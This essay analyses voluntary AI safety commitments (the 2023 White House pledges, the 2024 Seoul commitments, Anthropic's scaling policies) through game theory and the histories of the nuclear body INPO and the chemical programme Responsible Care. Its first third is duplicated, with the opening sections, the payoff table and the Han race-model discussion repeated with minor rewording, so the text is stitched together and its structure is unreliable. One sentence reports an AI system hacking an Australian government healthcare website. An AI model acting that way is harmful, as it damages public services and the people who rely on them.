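# What past industry self-regulation implies for voluntary AI safety commitments

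## What AI companies have pledged and why pledges hold or fail

In industry self-regulation, the firms in an industry set and enforce rules for their own conduct, with little or no state involvement. Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers, molecular biologists, stockbrokers and social media companies have tried versions of it. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have tried it too, mostly through voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges a firm to make or keep. Governments brokered and announced the best known of these commitments but gained no power to punish a company that broke one. Scholars and advocates draw opposite conclusions from other industries about whether safety promises hold when nobody can punish a breach. Much depends on exactly what the companies promised and what a company gains by breaking its promise.

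### The promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from a US privacy group, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

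*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), published by the White House, lists the companies' commitments. They promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), with attention to weapons, cyberattacks and the models' capacity to copy themselves. They promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish the capabilities and limits of each significant new model, prioritise research on harms such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change. Some of these promises are demanding, but others hardly constrain the companies. For example, a company that already sells AI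 for medical research meets the last one without changing anything. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than those on the market in July 2023. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the text provides for no inspectors or penalties.

Sixteen companies signed a second set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Chinese, Korean and Emirati firms among them. "Frontier" AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. In the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company pledges to set the threshold at which a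 severe risk from a model would become intolerable, assess how close its models come to it, and describe what it will do if one reaches it. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold, the company pledges not to develop or deploy the model. The company sets the threshold itself, with outside input, and judges whether a model has crossed it. It may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. The signatories also pledge to explain publicly how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing whether they keep to their own policies.

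The Seoul signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework, also called a scaling policy or preparedness policy, sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, counts 11 other companies that have followed. The frameworks mainly pair capabilities with safeguards. For example, a model crosses one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) if it can significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons. The matching safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users whom the company exempts from the filters,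 and security controls.

### Why breaking a promise can pay

Safeguards cost money and cause delays, and for a company in a race the delays are worse. Suppose, for illustration, that two labs have signed the same costly pledge and that their earnings depend on who keeps it. Each cell lists Lab A's earnings first.

| | Lab B keeps the pledge | Lab B breaks the pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A keeps the pledge | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
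| Lab A breaks the pledge | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B keeps its word, A earns 10 by breaking the pledge and 8 by keeping it. If B breaks its word, A earns 5 by breaking the pledge and 3 by keeping it. A therefore earns 2 more by breaking the pledge, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both break it and earn 5, when both could have earned 8 by keeping it. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them do worse than if they had cooperated. A lab that breaks the pledge while the other keeps it is free-riding, because it benefits from the good reputation the joint pledge brings and leaves the cost to its rival.

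If a lab that breaks the pledge incurs a penalty *f* with probability *p*, its expected payoff falls by *pf*. When the other lab keeps the pledge, breaking it earns 10 − *pf* and keeping it earns 8. When the other lab breaks it, the figures are 5 − *pf* and 3. In both cases, keeping the pledge earns more once *pf* exceeds 2. With *p* = 0.25, *f* must exceed 8, which is all a lab earns when both keep the pledge. If only one breach in twenty is penalized, *f* must exceed 40.

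Repetition can partly substitute for a penalty. If the labs face the same choice repeatedly, and each keeps the pledge only until the other breaks it, a lab that breaks it gains 2 once and then loses 3 in every later round. Keeping the pledge is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is above 40%. But this works only if rivals notice the breach and later rounds are worth having. A lab that expects the winner of the current race to take the whole market has little to fear from later retaliation.

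Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic gives a collective action problem as the reason, arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the change, points to older language under which the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

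Several of Anthropic's promises are now conditional. If it clearly leads the field with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does. A conditional promise is a way for a lab to avoid the cell in the table above where it keeps its word and gets 3. But a rival can still get 10 for as long as its breach stays hidden, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which scenario it is in.

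The two-lab game also leaves out motives other than earnings. In November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new advanced models, which the game would not predict.

### A race in which promises bind

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) analysed a fuller version of the game in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Two developers race through many rounds towards a large prize. In each round, a safe developer gives up some of its payoff and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one gives up nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*. An unsafe winner runs a risk *r* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategies earn more, and the researchers calculated which strategies prevail in the long run.

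Without pledges or penalties, the outcome depends on the risk, *r*. When *r* is below 1 − 1/*s*, unsafe development is better for both the individual developer and the pair. When *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), safe development is better for the individual and the pair. Risks between these thresholds form a dilemma zone, where the developers would do better if both were safe but imitation leads them to be unsafe. With *s* = 1.5, the value in most of the researchers' runs, the dilemma zone covers risks from about 33% to 78%.

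A rule that punishes every unsafe developer can help in the dilemma zone, but it also suppresses risk-taking at low values of *r*, where the model counts risk-taking as beneficial. So Han and colleagues let developers choose whether to sign a mutual promise to be safe. Only signatories that break the promise are sanctioned, by a cut in their speed. Either the other signatory imposes the sanction and loses some speed itself, or an outside institution imposes it. Both arrangements improved safety in the dilemma zone without disrupting low-risk innovation. This was partly due to the sanction and partly because the developers who punish act safely only with partners who have also signed, so developers who don't sign cannot exploit them. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some developers continued to sign and then cut corners.

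I don't think the paper supports pledges such as the 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul commitments as they stand, although its title sounds like an endorsement. In the paper's model, only signing is voluntary. Once two developers have signed, the promise binds them and a breach carries a penalty. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets one.

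## What AI companies have pledged and why pledges hold or fail

In industry self-regulation, the firms in an industry set and police rules for their own conduct, with little or no state involvement. Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers, molecular biologists, stockbrokers and social media companies have all tried some version of it. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have tried it too, mostly through voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges a firm to make or keep. Governments brokered and announced the best-known commitments but gained no power from them to punish a company that broke one. Scholars and advocates draw opposite conclusions from the record of other industries about whether a safety promise holds when nobody can punish a breach. Much depends on what exactly the companies promised and what a company gains by breaking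 its promise.

### The promises

In July 2023 seven companies agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from a US privacy group, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

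The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), with attention to weapons, cyberattacks and models' capacity to copy themselves. They promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish the capabilities and limits of each significant new model, prioritise research on harms such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change. Some of these promises are demanding, but others hardly constrain the companies. For example, a company that sells AI for medical research already keeps the last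 one. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than those on the market in July 2023. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the text provides for no inspector or penalty.

Sixteen companies signed a further set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Chinese, Korean and Emirati firms among them. "Frontier" AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company pledges to set the threshold at which a severe risk from a model would become intolerable, assess how close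 its models are to that threshold, and describe what it will do if a model reaches it. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all. The company sets the threshold itself, with outside input, and judges whether a model has crossed it. It may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The signatories also pledge to explain publicly how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing whether they keep to their own policies.

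The Seoul signatories also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework, also called a scaling policy or preparedness policy, states which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. At its core, a framework pairs capabilities with safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons. The matching safeguards include filters against dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users exempt from the filters, and tighter security.

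### Why breaking a promise can pay

Safeguards cost money and take time, and the delay is worse for a company in a race. For illustration, suppose two labs have signed the same costly pledge and their earnings depend on which of them keep it. Lab A's earnings come first in each cell.

| | Lab B keeps the pledge | Lab B breaks the pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A keeps the pledge | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
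| Lab A breaks the pledge | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

Suppose two AI labs, A and B, make a joint pledge. If B keeps it, A earns 10 by breaking it and 8 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A earns 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. A therefore earns 2 more by breaking the pledge, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both break the pledge and earn 5, when both could have earned 8 by keeping it. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A lab that breaks the pledge while the other keeps it is free-riding, because it benefits from the reputation the joint pledge brings but leaves its rival to do what the pledge requires.

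If a lab that breaks its pledge incurs a penalty *f* with probability *p*, its expected penalty is *pf*. When the other lab keeps its pledge, breaking earns 10 − *pf* and keeping earns 8. When the other lab breaks its pledge, breaking earns 5 − *pf* and keeping earns 3. In both cases, keeping the pledge earns more once *pf* exceeds 2. With *p* = 0.25, *f* must exceed 8, which is a lab's entire payoff when both keep their pledges. If only one breach in twenty leads to a penalty, *f* must exceed 40.

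Repetition can partly substitute for a penalty. If the labs face the same choice repeatedly, and each keeps the pledge only until the other breaks it, a lab that breaks it gains 2 once and then loses 3 in every later round. Each lab does better by keeping the pledge as long as the chance of another round is above 40%. But this requires that rivals notice the breach and that the lab still has something to gain in later rounds. A lab that expects the winner of the current race to take the whole market has little to fear from retaliation afterwards.

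Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the 2026 revision, points to older language that already said the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explains this split as a response to a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

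Some of Anthropic's promises are now conditional. If it clearly leads the field with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does. A conditional promise is a way for a lab to avoid the cell in the table above where it keeps its word and gets 3. But a rival can still get 10 while its breach stays hidden, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

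The two-lab game leaves out motives other than earnings, and it would not predict Anthropic's pause on the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reported the pause in November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### A race in which promises bind

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues modelled a fuller version of the game in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). Two developers race over many rounds for a large prize. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*. An unsafe winner has a probability *r* of losing its gains in a disaster. Developers tend to copy strategies that earn more, and the researchers calculated which strategies prevail in the long run.

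Without pledges or penalties, the outcome depends on the risk, *r*. When *r* is below 1 − 1/*s*, unsafe development pays best both for the individual developer and for the two together. When *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), safe development pays best for both. Values between these thresholds form a dilemma zone, where the developers would do better if both were safe but imitation drives them to be unsafe. With *s* = 1.5, the value in most of the researchers' runs, this zone runs from a risk of about 33% to 78%.

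Punishing every unsafe developer can help in the dilemma zone, but it also suppresses risk-taking at low values of *r*, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. So Han and colleagues let developers choose whether to sign a mutual promise to be safe. Only signatories that break the promise are punished, by a cut in speed. Either the other signatory imposes the punishment, which also slows itself, or an outside institution does. Both arrangements improved safety in the dilemma zone without disrupting low-risk innovation. This was partly because of the punishment and partly because the developers who punish act safely only with partners who have also signed, so developers that don't sign cannot exploit them. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some developers still signed and then cut corners.

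The paper's result does not carry over to the 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul pledges as written, although its title reads like an endorsement of such pledges. In the model, developers choose whether to sign, but once two have signed, a breach carries a penalty. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets one.

Even for binding promises, the model makes generous assumptions. It assumes that there are only two developers, that safe development is always slower and more expensive, that the sanction reliably slows the offender, and that every breach is detected, which amounts to setting *p* at 1 in the worked example. The payoffs also cover only the developers' own gains and losses. Including harm to people outside the race would shrink the range of risks over which unsafe development counts as collectively better.

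### What can stand in for a fine

A sanction can be imposed without a court, for example through damage to the violator's public reputation, as Han and colleagues suggest. If outsiders cannot tell labs apart, one lab's accident could make the public distrust all of them, which gives every lab a reason to worry about the most careless one. The careless lab bears only a share of the damage, so the others need a way to put pressure on it. One option is a body in which firms see each other's safety results and executives must explain bad ones to their peers, like the one American nuclear operators created after the Three Mile Island accident.

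Insurers can raise a lab's premium or refuse to cover it, and they have a reason to inspect labs because they pay for accidents. But they need to price the risk, which is hard when that kind of accident has never happened. Customers can leave, but they seldom know whether a lab ran the tests it promised, and those who want the newest model soonest reward labs that skip tests to release faster. A large buyer that writes an audit into its contract has more leverage.

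Companies may also keep their pledges because they expect government to legislate if the industry does not police itself. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1992), a standard work on how states and firms share the job of regulating, describes how firms often follow their trade association's advice to cooperate with a requirement. If the industry fails to make the requirement work, a political backlash may bring a more intrusive regime. The association therefore has a motive to discipline members that benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating themselves. The White House made this kind of threat openly in 2023 when it called the AI companies' commitments a first step towards binding obligations. Such a threat influences companies only as far as they believe it, and it can fade with a change of government.

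### Rules with the state behind them

Ayres and Braithwaite thought that firms could often inspect themselves better than the state could. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. But company inspectors lack power over their own management. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a voluntary programme will stop violations that cost the firm money or make no difference to it, and a few that are profitable in the short term. Management commonly ignores recommendations that would cost the firm more. If they are right, we would expect AI companies to keep promises that cost them little, such as testing a model they would have tested anyway, but to break more expensive ones, such as holding back a finished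 model.

Their remedy is enforced self-regulation. Each firm writes rules to fit its own circumstances. Public interest groups comment on the draft, and a public agency approves it or sends it back if it is too weak. The firm sets up and pays for an independent inspection group, and government inspectors mainly check that this group is independent and tough. If management overrules the group, the firm's compliance director must report it to the agency and is criminally liable for failing to do so. Breaking the approved rules is an offence. Because the rules cover one firm, the agency can revise them faster than a legislature can amend a general law, which makes the approach attractive for a technology that changes every few months. Under a voluntary safety framework, the firm also writes its own rules, but the law does not require it to have them approved, submit to inspection or follow them.

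Penalties in this scheme form a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, with persuasion. A firm that resists gets a warning letter, then civil fines, then criminal prosecution, then a shutdown or a suspended licence, and finally loses its licence for good. An agency that can only revoke licences can hardly ever punish, because the public would find revocation excessive for most offences, and firms know that. In the terms of the worked example, *f* is enormous but *p* is close to zero, so the penalty deters nobody. A parallel pyramid applies to whole industries. The state begins with self-regulation and makes clear that it will move if necessary to enforced self-regulation, then to ordinary regulation in which officials decide when to punish, and then to regulation in which punishment is automatic. In a later summary, *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite argues that firms cooperate at the base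 because they can see that the state is able to escalate. He adds that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party takes part alongside the state and business.

The evidence in Ayres and Braithwaite's 1992 book is suggestive at best. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, one cluster had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or keeping new drugs off the market, and hardly ever used them. That fits the theory, but Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than others. The approach is also difficult to apply to dangerous technologies, because a regulator that starts with persuasion and escalates after each breach is counting on the early breaches being survivable.

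Enforced self-regulation is a form of meta-regulation, in which the state regulates how firms regulate themselves and leaves the detailed rules to them. Ayres and Braithwaite call their own theory "metaregulatory", but the state can also practise meta-regulation without approving each firm's rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar approach for frontier AI. The law would require developers to follow high-level safety principles, regulators and third parties would closely monitor compliance, and governments would add specific rules as knowledge improves. The proposal assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that their incentives diverge from the public interest, and that regulators, who know less, can still judge whether a company's practices are adequate. The last assumption matters most, because a regulator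 that cannot make that judgement has to take the company's word. Lawmakers have already borrowed from the companies' own safety frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

Four questions therefore apply to any industry that has promised to police itself. Who checks whether firms keep the rules, and how much can the checkers see? Who can punish a firm that breaks the rules, and would they do it? Does one firm's failure hurt all its rivals, giving them a reason to care? Does government enforce the rules, or is it ready to replace them with its own?

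## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and chemicals after Bhopal

American nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers both began to regulate themselves after a disaster turned the public against their whole industry. A chief executive could lose his job under the nuclear programme, but for more than a decade the chemical programme had no serious penalty for members that ignored it. The nuclear record looks much better, although the two industries also differed in ways other than sanctions.

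### Why rivals would police each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Nobody was injured, but the clean-up cost more than $1 billion, and utilities that had nothing to do with the accident faced calls for stricter regulation or an end to nuclear power. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of what followed *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). *Wall Street as Community of Fate* (Omarova, 2011) uses the term "community of fate" for an industry whose members believe that one firm's failure will have severe consequences for them all. Nuclear utilities had good reason to believe this. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan kept nearly all its reactors shut for several years, and Germany decided to give up nuclear power.

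But the operators' shared risk did not prompt them to act before 1979. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that a 1975 law already required them to contribute to each other's losses after a major accident. They would pay only after an accident, and they set up no effective body to check on each other until one happened. If AI companies are similar, knowing that a rival's disaster would hurt them may not be enough to make them act before the first one.

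Omarova describes other pressures on the utilities. They already answered to a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and they feared that Congress would impose much stricter oversight or close their plants. They also could not move a reactor abroad to escape the rules. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

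INPO sends each plant a team that includes evaluators on loan from other utilities. The team watches operators and maintenance crews at work, checks for problems found on earlier visits, and presents its findings to the utility's top executives at an exit meeting. If a plant does badly, INPO schedules its next inspection early and makes extra visits in between to check on progress.

INPO also grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. According to Rees, its president shows every plant's grade to the chief executives of all the utilities at a yearly meeting. An executive with a bad grade has to face the other executives, who would suffer from an accident at his plant and know enough about reactors to see through excuses.

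The grades also affect how much utilities pay for insurance. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout explains that a utility must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and that NEIL considers INPO's inspections when setting the premium. Leaving INPO would therefore be expensive, even though the law doesn't require membership.

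The NRC relies on INPO to oversee the training of operators and maintenance workers. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, as saying that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But only the NRC can revoke a plant's licence or order it to shut down.

INPO also has the advantage that much of what it asks for is profitable for utilities. One of its executives told Camacho that a utility spends roughly $10 million recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown, so a plant that avoids shutdowns makes more money. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect a voluntary programme to do well on this sort of problem. A utility whose management doesn't want to hear the criticism is a harder test.

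### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was such a case. INPO's inspectors reported declining performance there in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant a 5, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". Pate met privately with the chief executive and the chief operating officer in April 1986. That autumn the grade improved to a 4.

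On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired from General Electric to make its operators more professional. They first complained to the utility's management, without result, and then went to the NRC. INPO had known for more than two years that the plant was badly run, but it had not fixed the problems or discovered the worst of them.

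Pate described this history in a January 1988 letter to the head of a special committee of the company's board. Austin (1988), then the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC. INPO had rated the plant 5 again after the shutdown. The company at first refused to show INPO its interviews with staff, and agreed only after Pate insisted. In the interviews, staff described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. Pate told the directors that corporate management was at fault, that nobody there appeared to have been held accountable, and that the recent reorganisation would not fix the problem. He asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

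The board held a special meeting on 1 February to consider INPO's criticisms, according to a legal filing by the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988). Austin resigned two days later, according to a chronology by the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA). In March the company announced that its chief executive would retire after the annual meeting in April, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988). Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO orchestrated the firing of the two executives by leaking damning information to the NRC. The letter shows that Pate acted more openly, telling the directors what he thought and asking the company itself to pass it on.

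It is hard to say how much of this INPO could have done alone. By the time Pate wrote, the plant had been idle for nine months and the NRC had already rejected the company's claim that the trouble was confined to the plant. The NRC later proposed a fine of $1.25 million, less than half a per cent of the $300 million that a company spokesman estimated the shutdown had cost. The shutdown was a far heavier penalty than the fine, and only the regulator could impose it. INPO contributed a detailed diagnosis that blamed named levels of management and came from people the directors could not easily dismiss as ignorant or hostile. INPO had made much the same diagnosis in 1985 without getting anyone removed.

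### How much credit INPO deserves

The United States has had no comparable reactor accident since 1979. According to Camacho's summary, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that it led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. These results measure reliability, which is related to safety but differs from it because a plant can run smoothly for years while a dangerous fault develops.

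Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. The NRC also regulated the same plants throughout, and operators gained experience. Trout calls the industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation but considers the regulator an important part of the explanation. He reports the argument that the programme survives only because the industry still fears more regulation.

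Critics doubt that the regulator was so strict. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the US watchdog group POGO, criticized the NRC for closing 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring anything of operators. If the NRC was as weak as this suggests, either INPO deserves more of the credit for the good record or the industry was lucky. We can't tell which from the record, because severe accidents are rare even at badly run plants like Peach Bottom, which never had one.

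INPO's secrecy makes it even harder for outsiders to judge. Pate marked his letter "private and confidential", and INPO doesn't publish its grades. Operators have reason to speak more frankly when their remarks won't be made public, but the public can't tell whether the grades are honest. In September 1988 Pennsylvania's governor ordered Philadelphia Electric and INPO to release files on Peach Bottom. The company appealed, and the state didn't reach an agreement on access until February 1989.

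INPO now has trouble recruiting. In April 2026 Camacho found that of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Most of the others are start-ups that have never built a reactor. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. A former NRC official said that new firms question any expense that doesn't help them make money and have not seen what INPO does for a plant's reliability. Some may still join. Oklo hopes to, and INPO has signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies outside its current group of 11 suppliers.

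The timing is awkward because the NRC plans to inspect power plants less, and Nieh has defended this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That argument works for utilities that have accepted INPO's inspections for decades, but not for a company that has never let INPO in. A regulator that relies on self-regulation in this way also weakens the threat of regulation that helped to create it.

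### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed as many as 4,000 people and injured tens of thousands. Canadian chemical manufacturers launched the Responsible Care programme the next year, and the American industry's trade association adopted it in 1988. Omarova finds that the programme arose under much the same conditions as INPO, including public anger and the prospect of new laws. Chemical companies also depend on one another, since many of their best customers are other chemical companies.

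Members promised to follow principles and codes on pollution, safety and dealings with the public. The chief executives of large companies chaired the association and lent the programme their authority. But members largely assessed themselves, with no insurer requiring good results and no INPO-style team grading their plants.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They used federally required reports of toxic emissions from about 3,600 American plants and 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They compared each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type. Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than non-members to begin with and improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

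Comparing members with non-members can mislead if the firms that join differ in ways that also affect their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, corrected for firms' choice to join. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equals nearly four years of that decline.

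If nobody checks whether members deserve their membership, companies with bad records gain the most from joining, because they share the reputation of cleaner members. Clean companies gain less, and may even lose if the public begins to associate membership with polluters. Economists call this adverse selection. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats it as one of three dangers for such programmes, alongside free-riding and moral hazard, which is the temptation to take less care once someone else bears some of the consequences. Moral hazard could explain why membership might make pollution worse, since a company has less to fear from polluting if its membership reassures neighbours and officials.

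The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), which covers 1988 to 2010, estimates that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two-thirds. One possible reason is that an explosion makes the news and damages every chemical company's reputation, while routine emissions seldom do. Responsible Care seems to have done better where a failure was visible and hurt the whole industry, so it would be too strong to say simply that the program failed.

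The industry changed the programme after the early criticism. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied to Lenox that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. Members later also had to have outside auditors certify their management systems. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King described newer research in which he, Lenox and Ann Terlaak found that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated.

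This is some evidence that the reforms helped, but it is less direct than the earlier comparisons of pollution by members and similar non-members. An auditor who certifies a management system checks mainly whether a company has sound procedures and follows them, so a company can pass and still pollute more than its neighbours. An AI audit could have the same weakness if the auditor checks that a lab ran its own tests but not whether those tests were any good.

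Responsible Care also benefited its members in ways that had little to do with cleaner plants. King wrote that it raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public concern about the danger of their products. Barnett and King found in 2008 that it lessened the harm that members' mistakes did to the rest of the industry. That protects careful firms but gives them less reason to police careless ones, because their reputations are less closely tied.

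### An INPO for AI

Several writers think that AI companies should copy the nuclear industry. Simpson, Ortega and Trager draw lessons from nuclear power and aviation in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), and argue that industry bodies can use AI companies' own expertise to deal with new risks. They make five recommendations to these bodies and two to national regulators. Bhardwaj argued in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026) that the largest AI companies increasingly see themselves as hostages of one another and that nuclear power offers a blueprint. He cited an AI system's hack of an Australian government healthcare website as a warning of worse to come.

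Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, makes the most detailed case. He expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage every developer, perhaps badly enough to bring on a new "AI winter", a long period with little funding or interest. He adds that the danger remains even if developers mean well, because when many of them each decide alone whether a powerful system is safe to release, the one that most underestimates the risk is likely to release it first. This problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, gives them a reason to let others check their judgement.

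The analogy has serious weaknesses because INPO had to solve a much milder collective action problem than AI companies face. Utilities barely competed with each other. Most sold electricity in their own territories at state-approved prices, so a utility that spent an extra month on repairs did not lose its customers to a rival. It could also share what it learned without giving away an advantage. An AI company that delays a model may lose customers within weeks, and the details of its safety tests can show rivals what the model can do.

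Trout accepts that the problem is severe among AI companies and proposes making participation compulsory. The law would require major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they own together. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that covers only itself. The policyholders would elect the mutual's board, which would give each company some say over the others' conduct. Government backing would also protect the companies from antitrust law, which can treat an agreement between competitors to hold back a product as illegal collusion.

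This is a reasonable answer to the problem of competition, but it no longer relies on a voluntary body alone. Trout concedes that insurers would struggle to price the risk without accident data, but he argues that they would still focus more on rare catastrophes than optimistic founders do, because their business is to cover such losses.

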